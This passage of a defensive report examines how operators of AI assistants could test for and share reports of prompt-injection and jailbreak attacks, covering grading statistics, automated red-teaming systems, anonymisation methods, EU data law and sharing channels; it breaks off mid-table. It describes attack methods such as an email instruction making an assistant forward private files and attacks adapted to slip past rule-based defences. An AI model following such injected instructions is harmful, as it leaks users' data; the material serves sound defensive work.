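A jailbreak test usually has to judge a text answer, because the harm is in what the model writes, and the grader is often another model. *AgentRedBench* (2026) makes grading easier by naming a specific token, web address or destination in every scenario in its final set. The grader looks for that item instead of judging the "spirit" of the attack. This works well for leaks but less well for dangerous advice, where a grader needs a detailed description of what counts as harmful help.

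Grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks truly succeed, and the grader misses 10% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. It would flag 9 real successes and about 20 false ones, so the measured success rate would be 2.9% instead of 1%, and about two thirds of the flagged attacks would be failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case at OpenAI. When the researchers replayed human-written attacks from the Gray Swan contest against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which human inspection showed to be a grading error.

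Staff can review every flagged answer when there are only a few. Successful attacks that the grader missed are harder to find because they are among hundreds of answers it passed, so staff should also read a random sample of the passed answers.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

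(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a completely clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

An attacker who can try repeatedly may still get through. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 tries if the true success rate equals the upper bound.

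| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Wang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper bound of about 20% for 15 clean runs and 11% for 30. The 3/n shortcut applies only when there are no successes. With one success in 60 runs, the upper bound is just under 8%. The shortcut also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader detects only 80% of successes, the bound for 60 clean runs rises from about 5% to about 6%.

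Sixty runs are far more than enough to notice that an old fault has returned at its former rate of 70%, but they are too few to support a claim that INSTRUCTION-X is harmless to an assistant that handles thousands of outside emails a day.

### Why generated variants are not a sample of real attacks

The same attack can be worded in many ways, so developers generate variants of it for the test suite. A model can paraphrase INSTRUCTION-X, translate it, or move it from the body of the email to an attachment. Developers also train filters on such variants, an approach that the benchmark RapidResponseBench measures. Each variant has to keep the original goal and still work on at least one reference system, so that the suite doesn't fill with attacks that fail only because they are broken.

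Models often write broken tests. In *AgentRedBench*, 258 raw scenarios entered the candidate pool and 1,516 were rejected. Some of the rejected scenarios used tools that did not exist, and others contradicted the data in the simulated accounts. Before every experiment, the researchers also ran two simple scenarios, harmless requests to send a Gmail message and a Slack message, to check that the test system and the grader worked.

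If a company runs 300 variants and none succeeds, the formula gives an upper bound of 1%, but this is valid only if the variants are independent draws from the attacks the company will face. Variants usually aren't independent of each other. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 wordings with 30 runs each, and each wording either always works or never does. The company then has only 10 independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

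Real tests fall between these cases, but the results from Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. Differences between tests explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the tests, and none of them caused harm in 51.

The variants also come from a different source than real attacks, because a generator starts from an attack that somebody has already seen and tends to produce versions that resemble it. Wallace and colleagues saw this even in a model they trained to attack, which often settled on a narrow set of strategies when they trained it against a single target. Real attackers keep what works on their target and drop what fails. B can't learn how often strangers will try something else by rewording INSTRUCTION-X.

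B should therefore report results by pattern as well as by run. "No successes in 300 runs across 10 patterns" is more informative than a success rate of zero. B can keep one set of variants fixed, so that results from different releases are comparable, and use a different model to generate a new set for each release. If the new set succeeds more often than the fixed one, B has probably fitted its defences to the old wordings.

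### Open tools that accept new attacks

Operators can use existing test software instead of building their own. In garak, a new attack is added as a "probe", a small piece of code that supplies the prompts and specifies a "detector" to evaluate the replies. The maintainers accept a probe if it is novel, if an article or experiment shows that it gets past something that existing probes do not, and if it has enough varied prompts. Thirty prompts is a reasonable minimum, and contributors may generate them from templates. The contributor adds a reference, category tags, a goal, a code for the behaviour that the attack tries to cause, and a setting for whether the probe runs by default. Contributors must also document the probe, and automated checks enforce this.

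garak can also run one technique across many goals, which fits the separation of technique and goal in the record for INSTRUCTION-X. A probe that sends prompts and examines replies suits jailbreaks better than the email attack, though, because the email test also needs an inbox and a log of sent messages. The requirement to demonstrate an attack could be awkward for confidential reports as well. If A doesn't want its incident in public code, the members could keep a private probe in the same format.

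*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) credits another framework, Microsoft's PyRIT, with establishing systematic ways to generate prompt attacks, which would make it most useful at the variant stage. For agents, Inspect Evals packages the *AgentDojo* framework as a test that an operator can install and run on a chosen model. The test measures both whether the agent resists injections and whether it completes its ordinary tasks, so it would expose an agent that stayed safe by doing nothing.

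MITRE, which runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacker techniques against AI systems, is working on tests that play through an attack from start to finish. Security staff call this adversary emulation. MITRE's 2025 plan, set out in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025), included reproducible vulnerability reports and structured playbooks for emulating attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one of the first emulation scenarios was prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE wrote the code as playbooks for Ansible, a program that carries out lists of setup and operating steps, so that a user can easily switch to a different model.

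This would suit B to F, which all use different models. In May 2026, however, the code's public release was still only planned, as were the plugins for Caldera, MITRE's platform for automated attack emulation. Cunningham and Dotter report no results from using the playbooks.

### Systems that write the tests themselves

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates both the search for new attacks and their use. Its strategy proposer agent searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year. It scores each paper on novelty, difference from attacks already in its library and reported success, then writes code for the promising ones. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. Each attack is tested on part of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the agent revises any that succeed less than 30% of the time. Attacks that pass validation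 join the library.

A separate red teaming agent turns a broad risk category or a specific request into test cases, chooses attacks from the library, and has a model judge the replies. It chooses attacks using a record of each one's success rate and cost, alone and in combination with others.

The researchers gave the system four human-made attacks, and it added eight. The success rate against Llama-3.1-70B was 75% with only the human-made attacks, 78% with only the added ones and 82% with both.

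Zhou and colleagues claim that AutoRedTeamer has a 20% higher success rate and 46% lower cost than existing methods. On Llama, it beat the best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, by 15 percentage points, a relative gain of 22% over AutoDAN-Turbo's 67%. The cost figure matches a comparison with PAIR, an older method that needed 26 model queries per test case to AutoRedTeamer's 14. AutoDAN-Turbo used only 8 queries per case, but it needed about 60,000 to prepare, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer. The paper also claims a higher success rate on every model, but in its own results AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o, at 76% to 69%.

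AutoRedTeamer learns attacks from papers, but real attackers may use different methods. When Google searched the public web, it found no significant use of the more advanced injection methods that researchers published in 2025. A similar agent could read incident reports instead, but the 30% validation threshold would have to be lower. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would fail validation, even though a persistent attacker could use it successfully.

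*Jailbreak Foundry* is a 2026 successor with a stronger check on accuracy. One model plans the test from the paper, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line. The system converted 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, whereas Fang and colleagues say that manual conversion leaves new attacks out of test suites for weeks or months. The reproduced attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that average. The typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points, and the extremes were 16 points below the published rate and 20 above it. Versioned releases with regression tests are still future work. Fang and colleagues also warn that a paper or its code could contain a prompt injection aimed at the conversion system, and a poisoned incident report could do the same.

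*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) extends automated testing to agents. Its red-teaming agent has a memory and a library of attack skills, and can place injections in prompts, tool descriptions and the surrounding data.

The system of Wang and colleagues comes closest to what a sharing body needs, because it starts from reports of real events. It built tests for an average of $3.28 each and eventually reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them, sometimes only with older or weaker models. In a trial with 26 builds, the automated checks and reviewer rejected all 8 faulty builds but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. A sharing body that relied on this reviewer would need people to find the sound tests among those it rejected.

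### Why passing known tests does not show robustness

An operator that keeps running the same test suite will eventually fix most of the weaknesses the suite exposes, and the developers of the operator's model may train on the same attacks. The success rate of those attacks then falls, whether or not the system has become harder to attack in other ways.

In a January 2025 agent-hijacking evaluation by CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, the attack success rate rose from 11% with existing attacks to 81% with new ones. The red team developed the new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and then tried them on tasks it had held back. The attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so it is unlikely that they merely exploited quirks of a few test cases. The evaluation covered only one model from 2024, but it shows that a model can look much better on old attacks and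 still be easy to hijack with new ones.

Wallace and colleagues give newer evidence from OpenAI. They trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, partly to use its attacks in training GPT-5.6. The results for GPT-5.6 depended heavily on which attacks they ran. After the correction for the grading error, it resisted all the replayed human attacks from the Gray Swan contest. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the contest's scenarios, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. On strong attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted only about 50% to 89% of the time. An operator that ran only the replayed attacks would have reported a perfect score. Wallace and colleagues say that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in limited datasets. The figures are OpenAI's own, and at least the GPT-Red trial on the contest scenarios left out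 the additional safeguards of a finished product.

Well-known attacks may lose their value as tests especially quickly. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published prompt injections against real products, including EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. The five current models they tested did harm in only 2 of 180 runs. Five of the eight attacks they later reran still worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. Training on public attacks or general improvement could explain the difference. The harm rate was also low partly because the injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 runs with logs.

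A regression test also sends the same text however the system responds, whereas an attacker can read each refusal and change approach. Mulla and colleagues studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but people eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took up.

Defences need to be tested in the same way as models. Wang and colleagues tested rules outside the model, such as spending limits and lists of permitted destinations, and then wrote attacks that took some of the rules into account. Their figures for the five models add up to harm in 26 of 730 runs with the ordinary attacks (about 4%) and 98 of 352 with the adapted ones (28%). The adapted attacks covered only some of the scenarios, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Many of the rules that failed checked the form of an action, and the adapted attack changed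 only the form. Defences that tracked where data came from did much better, with harm in 3 of 62 adapted runs.

B can apply this when it repairs its own assistant. If it blocks mail to unknown addresses and INSTRUCTION-X stops working, the regression test will pass from then on. Before closing the case, B's testers should spend some time trying to get the same file out despite the new rule, and add any attack that works to the suite.

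## Can reports be anonymised and still be useful?

The test record for INSTRUCTION-X contains invented names and a harmless marker file, but Company A has to produce it from a log full of real names. A must remove any details that could harm its users, its customers or itself, and keep the details that make the attack work. Sometimes the same detail is both risky to share and necessary to the attack. For example, some of Wang and colleagues' injections needed automatic image display, which a company might well regard as confidential.

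### What a raw report reveals

A's log holds everything the assistant read, including the other unread emails, which may name employees, patients or job applicants. Attached documents may contain A's customers' prices or plans. The system prompt and the list of tools show how the assistant works and what it is allowed to do. The report also reveals that someone attacked A, and perhaps that the attack worked. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) notes that automated defences can flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive data, so some reports will concern people who did nothing wrong.

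Protecting the people in the data is a separate task from hiding which company sent the report. A could replace every name in the emails, and the other members might still recognise A because it is the only member that uses that mail system. A could also report under a pseudonym and still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

The AI developer Anthropic, in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), treats links to an identifiable organisation as a matter of commercial confidentiality and links to a person or small group as a matter of privacy. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to re-identify users in data it planned to release. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. That clue was harmless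 among hundreds of thousands of conversations, but in a pool of six companies, a similar clue about an internal tool could identify the company that filed the report.

### Redaction and rewriting

Redaction replaces identifying details with placeholders. In an example from Gill and colleagues, "Transfer $5000 from John Smith's account 123456789" becomes "Transfer [AMOUNT] from [PERSON]'s account [ACCOUNT]". Software finds names, phone numbers and card numbers fairly well but can miss some. It will also leave in a phrase such as "the only surgeon at our Oslo clinic", which identifies someone without naming them.

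Redaction can also break the attack. If the software replaces the attacker's address with [EMAIL], the instruction no longer has a destination, and B's assistant may ignore it for that reason alone. Replacing the address with a working substitute, such as an invented address on a test server, avoids this problem.

Rewriting goes further by replacing the text with a general description, such as "a message from outside tells the assistant to forward a private file". This lets the writer leave out most incidental details, but doesn't guarantee it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had four small models describe synthetic medical chats, with instructions to exclude personal information. Depending on the model, the patient's disease remained in 39% to 73% of the descriptions and the patient's gender in 53% to 63%. The chats were about the illness, so a useful description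 could hardly omit it, and it may not identify a patient whose name is left out. But many attack reports would also be hard to describe usefully without including sensitive details.

A description also costs the recipient some accuracy, as Fang and colleagues found with jailbreak tests written from papers alone.

### Hashes and embeddings

A hash function turns a text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can calculate the text from the code. Security companies have long exchanged hashes of malicious files. An ordinary hash is nearly useless for prompts, because changing one letter produces an unrelated code. It also does little to protect a text that someone can guess, since they can hash the guess and compare the codes.

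SimHash, a hashing method that produces similar codes for texts with similar wording, can still match texts after small changes. Gill and colleagues tested it on paraphrased attacks and measured an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so a paraphrase has an embedding close to the original's. This makes embeddings much better at finding reworded attacks, but an attacker can sometimes recover the text from them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from the embeddings of three models. For the most exposed model, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing. Longer texts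 may be harder to recover. The methods that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys all need access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Members of a sharing scheme would have access to the model, because they must all use the same one to compare their attacks.

BinaryShield, which Gill and colleagues built at Microsoft, tries to keep the matching and remove the text. It redacts the prompt, computes an embedding, and reduces each number to a single bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. It then flips some of the bits at random. The probability of keeping a bit is

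p = e^α / (e^α + 1),

where a smaller α means more noise. At α = 2, each bit has a 12% chance of flipping, so about 92 bits change in a fingerprint of 768. The F1 score on paraphrased attacks was 0.94. In a collection of 100,000 mostly harmless prompts, the correct match came first 79% of the time, compared with 85% for unprotected embeddings. At α = 1, about 27% of the bits flip, and in a collection of 50,000 the correct match came first only 44% of the time.

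The fingerprints of two unrelated prompts differ in about 384 of their 768 bits, while a prompt's fingerprint differs from its noisy version in about 92. This gap makes matching possible, but it also lets anyone who correctly guesses a prompt confirm the guess. The random flips protect each bit separately, so the protection for a whole prompt is much weaker than the figure for one bit suggests. Gill and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct prompts from the fingerprints. They designed the system for services inside one company, where other controls already apply.

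### Comparing and training without pooling data

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two operators find out which entries appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Standard versions look for exact matches, so the operators would have to compare agreed pattern names instead of attack texts. A dishonest operator can fill its list with guesses to find out what the other has seen. The larger drawback is that the result omits any attack only one operator has seen.

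Operators can also use federated learning to train a shared detector without sharing their logs. Each operator trains a copy of the detector on its own logs and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a coordinator, which averages them. These changes can still reveal training examples unless the operators add noise or encryption. An attack that only one operator has seen may have little effect on the average.

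The table shows what each method would give Company B.

| Method | What B receives about INSTRUCTION-X | Can B build a test from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The attack text with substitutes for private details | Yes, if the substitutes work |
| Rewriting | A description of the pattern | Yes, but the test may be weaker |
| Hash | A code that matches identical text | No |
| Noisy embedding | A fingerprint that matches similar text | Only if B finds a match in its own logs |
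| Private set intersection | A list of the patterns that both companies hold | Only for attacks B already has |
| Shared detector | A filter that may block similar messages | No |

B can use fingerprints and detectors to check whether it has received an attack, but it needs a test it can run to find out whether its assistant would have followed the attack.

### Clio, a worked example of grouping

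An operator can release only what many reports have in common, instead of altering individual reports. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude without reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works. A model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, with instructions to leave out private information. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups those that are close together. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

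Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. The researchers estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum counts and the final privacy check. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Clio found accounts that were working together to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude. An attack pattern shared by many users is close to what a sharing body would look for.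 Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed translations of explicit content, a gap that staff could turn into a test case.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. The researchers received only descriptions and counts of groups. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic withheld or altered categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These categories made up less than 5% of each study, but they would have been the most useful ones to an organisation that shares reports of attacks.

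Clio protects privacy through several imperfect layers, without a mathematical guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of it as an adversary who could add conversations to the data and knew a few facts about the target. With Claude models and 1,000 other conversations, they correctly inferred the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess without Clio's output. With 100,000 conversations and an adversary who knew more about the target, they still extracted the disease from 2% of the chats and made no wrong claims. The target chats were synthetic. The main experiments also left out Clio's final check, but they tested it separately and found it unreliable.

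Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because outsiders learn the dates of a study's sample only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College audit did not cover this kind of attack. Anthropic's argument would be weaker for an organisation that shares attack reports, because attackers write part of every report it receives.

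### Why a privacy threshold hides new attacks

Differential privacy provides the guarantee that Clio lacks. It limits how much one participant's data can change the probability of any published result. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Clio-like system at Google with this protection throughout. According to *SHIP* (2026), a later paper that uses Urania for comparison, Urania adds noise to keyword counts and group sizes before a model writes the descriptions.

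A sharing body could apply the same idea to attack reports. Suppose it counts the operators that have reported a pattern, adds random noise, and releases the pattern only if the noisy count is at least 5. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which is symmetric around zero and exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−t). If n operators have reported the pattern, the chance of release is

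½e^(−(5 − n)) if n is 5 or less, and 1 − ½e^(−(n − 5)) if n is 5 or more.

| Operators that reported the pattern | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 97.5% |
| 20 | over 99.999% |

The sharing body will almost always release a pattern that 20 operators have seen, which most of them probably know about already, but almost never one that only two have seen, even though nearly every other member could still prepare for it. Every new attack starts with a count of one. About 40% of the templates that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web appeared only once, and a rule like this would have hidden most of those. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio has the same weakness and is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

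In return for this loss, the rule gives each operator some deniability. One more report can multiply the chance of release by at most e, or about 2.7, as in the step from 0.9% to 2.5%. The protection weakens as an operator reports more patterns, because the limits multiply. For ten patterns, the combined limit is e^10, or about 22,000.

For a new attack, even the basic guarantee is incomplete. If the pattern is on the sharing body's list only because A reported it, its release proves that someone reported it. The chance of such a release is 0.9% (first row of the table). To reduce that to one in a million, the sharing body would have to raise the threshold to about 14. In a pool of six companies, a pattern that all six had reported would then have about a 0.015% chance of release.

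Running the rule again every week with fresh noise would eventually release rare patterns. A pattern with two reporters would have a 73% chance of release within a year. But each run gives observers more information about the count, so the privacy limits multiply as they do for separate patterns.

### Getting rare attacks past the threshold

The sharing body can have a trusted analyst review whatever falls below the threshold. An intermediary such as MITRE could employ the analyst. Anthropic does something similar when it uses Clio to search for misuse, letting a few authorised people see what the privacy rules hide from everyone else.

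The analyst would know that A had reported INSTRUCTION-X and could ask A about missing details. The analyst would rebuild the attack with invented names and release it without a count, a date or a source. B to F would learn that at least one member had seen the attack, but not which one. A's anonymity would depend on the analyst's discretion and the security of the analyst's files, and a court could order the sharing body to hand over those files.

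The analyst can also check whether anonymisation has weakened the attack by replaying the original and the anonymised version. If the original works in 14 of 20 replays and the anonymised version works in 13, the recipients have lost little. If the anonymised version works in only 3, the analyst has probably removed something the attack depends on and should replace it with an invented equivalent.

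A could also agree to release the pattern when no one else has reported it. The count protects A's identity, so A can waive that protection, but not for the people named in its emails. This would suit many indirect injections, because the attacker wrote the text and may have sent it to hundreds of companies without mentioning any of them. A targeted attack that names A's finance director would need more work.

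The sharing body could also send rare patterns to a small group of vetted members immediately and apply the threshold only to a wider release. This would limit who can try to identify A and how widely the attack method spreads. Waiting a random number of days before release would make it harder to link a report to a known outage at A, but it would leave members exposed for longer.

### What EU data protection law allows

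The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on the difference in July 2026, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under this draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If an organisation replaces its users' names in a report with codes and keeps the key, the report is still personal data for that organisation. It may be anonymous for the recipient, provided the recipient has no realistic way to identify the users.

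Whether the reports are personal data for the sharing body depends on who decides what it does with them. If it processes them on A's behalf, they are personal data for the sharing body whenever they are personal data for A. If it sets its own purposes, like a research institute that receives coded patient records for its own studies, the answer depends on whether it can identify people itself. A public feed has to meet a higher standard of anonymisation than a members-only one, because A must consider whether skilled readers such as investigative journalists could identify people.

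A dataset passes the guidance's three criteria if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link that record to information about the same person elsewhere, or infer something about an individual from the data. Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous but needs further analysis. A raw email would often fail, since its wording may be unique and the sender's mailbox contains a copy. An attack rebuilt in an invented mailbox should pass much more easily.

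Company A still has some duties when it anonymises a report for B. In a case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, the EU Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting personal data from people must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. A should therefore name the sharing body, or at least the kind of recipient, in its privacy notice before it collects the data.

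If a report still contains personal data, A needs a legal basis for sharing it. Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The recital mentions emergency response teams and providers of security services, among others, so an ordinary company that runs an assistant has a less certain claim. A prompt injection that steals files fits the recital's wording better than a jailbreak that produces offensive text. Health data needs a further legal ground, and the attacker's name or address can be personal data too. A will usually find it hard to show that sharing its users' details with other members is necessary when a cleaned version of the attack works equally well.

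The guidance may still change. It is open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### What keeping the logs costs customers

An operator can't report an attack if nobody kept a record of it. Many business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the model provider does not store their prompts or the model's replies. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, and *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 as one of them. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, become visible only across many requests.

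By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated safety flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

The requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester notes in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Customers could accept it or stay on older models. Those who wanted both the newer models and zero retention had to separate their work, which on Microsoft's cloud service meant a second subscription. For customers who accepted the requirement, a breach or a legal demand at Anthropic could now expose up to 30 days of confidential prompts.

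Customers objected, and Anthropic offered a different arrangement when it launched Fable 5.1 in September. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs will be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic will introduce the system in phases from the autumn and that eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until then. However, Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still lists 30-day retention as the rule for Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has authorised an exception.

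Customer-controlled storage also helps with attack sharing, because a company like A would hold the evidence and could decide what to report. A would also have to secure the logs and delete them on time. A short retention period limits that burden, but if A notices a file theft 40 days after the attack, a 30-day log will no longer contain the email that caused it.

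## Who shares with whom today, and in what form?

Company A has cleaned its report on INSTRUCTION-X and now needs somewhere to send it. The two best-documented channels for sharing attacks on AI systems are an agreement among six large developers and MITRE's exchange for AI incidents. A clearinghouse that the US government opened in July 2026 handles flaws that AI tools have found in ordinary software, though news coverage often groups it with these two channels. A vendor can usually fix such a flaw with a single patch, but no patch would protect everyone from INSTRUCTION-X, so companies B to F each need to test their own assistants.

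### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information under an agreement of March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Before the agreement, the Forum spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could exchange, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tested briefings on work that members had already published, such as several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and alerted researchers at the other companies.

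The agreement covers three categories of information. They differ in how easily a member could turn them into tests.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Use in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Direct, if the report includes the input |
| Threats | Possible attackers, attack vectors, technical indicators | Mostly helps monitoring, but can suggest a scenario |
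| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, hacking or model autonomy | Tests of what a model can do, whether or not anyone attacks it |

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. One is testing, through automated benchmarks and red teaming. Another is safety-related model development, which includes generating synthetic data for fine-tuning. A member that uses shared jailbreaks for both would have to keep some out of training for testing.

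The Frontier Model Forum has described the results only in general terms. Its early 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and safety protocols. A repository of jailbreaks is close to the raw material for a test suite. The Forum also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These datasets are the clearest public evidence that the exchange has produced tests, but they may contain few attacks observed in real use. In May 2026 the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gave no example.

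Company A isn't a member, so INSTRUCTION-X could enter this exchange only through A's model provider. Even then it might not qualify, because the agreement covers adversarial inputs but the Forum restricts it to major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. An attack pattern that works on assistants in many hospitals or banks might be serious enough, but one attempted file theft at A probably wouldn't be.

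Some members also use the Forum against adversarial distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The Forum's own descriptions of the agreement don't mention distillation, so the companies may be sharing this information under separate terms.

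Signs of distillation would be hard to turn into the kind of test cases B needs, because each question may be harmless on its own. The evidence is in the volume of requests and the links between accounts, which a recipient would use to monitor its traffic.

### MITRE's exchange and its public catalogue

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is open to many more organisations. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for the trusted group that receives anonymised data. This rewards companies for contributing, but it suits A better than B to F. B to F need the report most because they have never seen INSTRUCTION-X, but they may have no incident of their own to submit.

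The 16 organisations that worked with MITRE on the underlying project include banks, a hospital operator, security vendors and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre. Microsoft is the only one that also belongs to the Forum. MITRE's exchange therefore has much closer ties to companies that use AI systems than the Forum does, which brings together companies that build the models.

Only the trusted group sees the anonymised incident data, but MITRE publishes ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies in the phase that ended with the April 2026 update. Many of the additions concern agents and language models. MITRE also began monthly releases, added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, and produced its first rapid report on a new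 incident.

ATLAS gives A and the sharing body a common name for the pattern behind INSTRUCTION-X. If D later reports a differently worded version, an analyst can file both under the same technique instead of counting two unrelated attacks. But the names are broad, and one technique can include many patterns that need different tests. B also can't run a catalogue entry as a test, because the entry has no test inbox, payload or success rule. MITRE's planned emulation playbooks would supply some of these.

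### INSTRUCTION-X as a machine-readable record

B's software can process A's report automatically only if both companies use the same format. MITRE based its incident record on the STIX 2.1 standard, which divides a report into objects such as an attack pattern or an email message. Each object has an identifier and can refer to others. The table shows which objects A could use.

| STIX object | What it would contain | How well it fits |
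|---|---|---|
| Attack pattern | Name of the technique, description, link to ATLAS | Well, but the description is free text |
| Email message | Sender, subject and body | Well, once A has replaced private details |
| Indicator | A rule that matches an address or phrase | Poorly, since a reworded message won't match |
| Sighting | Number of sightings, first and last dates | Well, but the field for the location could identify A |
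| Software | Name, vendor and version of the model | Partly, with no field for the system prompt |
| Incident | Name and short description | Poorly, because STIX 2.1 defines few other fields |
| Course of action | Recommended repair | Partly, because a person has to carry it out |

STIX was designed for conventional attacks, which a recipient can often stop by blocking an address or a file. It has no standard fields for several parts of INSTRUCTION-X's test record, including the assistant's permissions, the success rule, the replay results, the control message and the harmless look-alikes. Some of these gaps can make a vulnerable system look safe, as missing product details did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

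STIX allows extensions, so the sharing body could add the missing fields, but only members whose software supports the extension could use them. The body could also attach a complete test as a file. Members would then have to agree on software to run it, and each would still have to connect the test to its own mail system.

TAXII 2.1 is a companion standard for delivering STIX records over the web. The sharing body would run a server with a collection for attacks on email assistants, and each member's software would check it at intervals for new records. The standard doesn't define a way for the server to push records to members, so a member that checks once a day will wait up to 24 hours for INSTRUCTION-X, and 12 on average.

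The sharing body also has to tell recipients how widely they may share the report. It usually does this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the report | What B could do with INSTRUCTION-X |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | Let one analyst read it, but not add it to a shared test suite |
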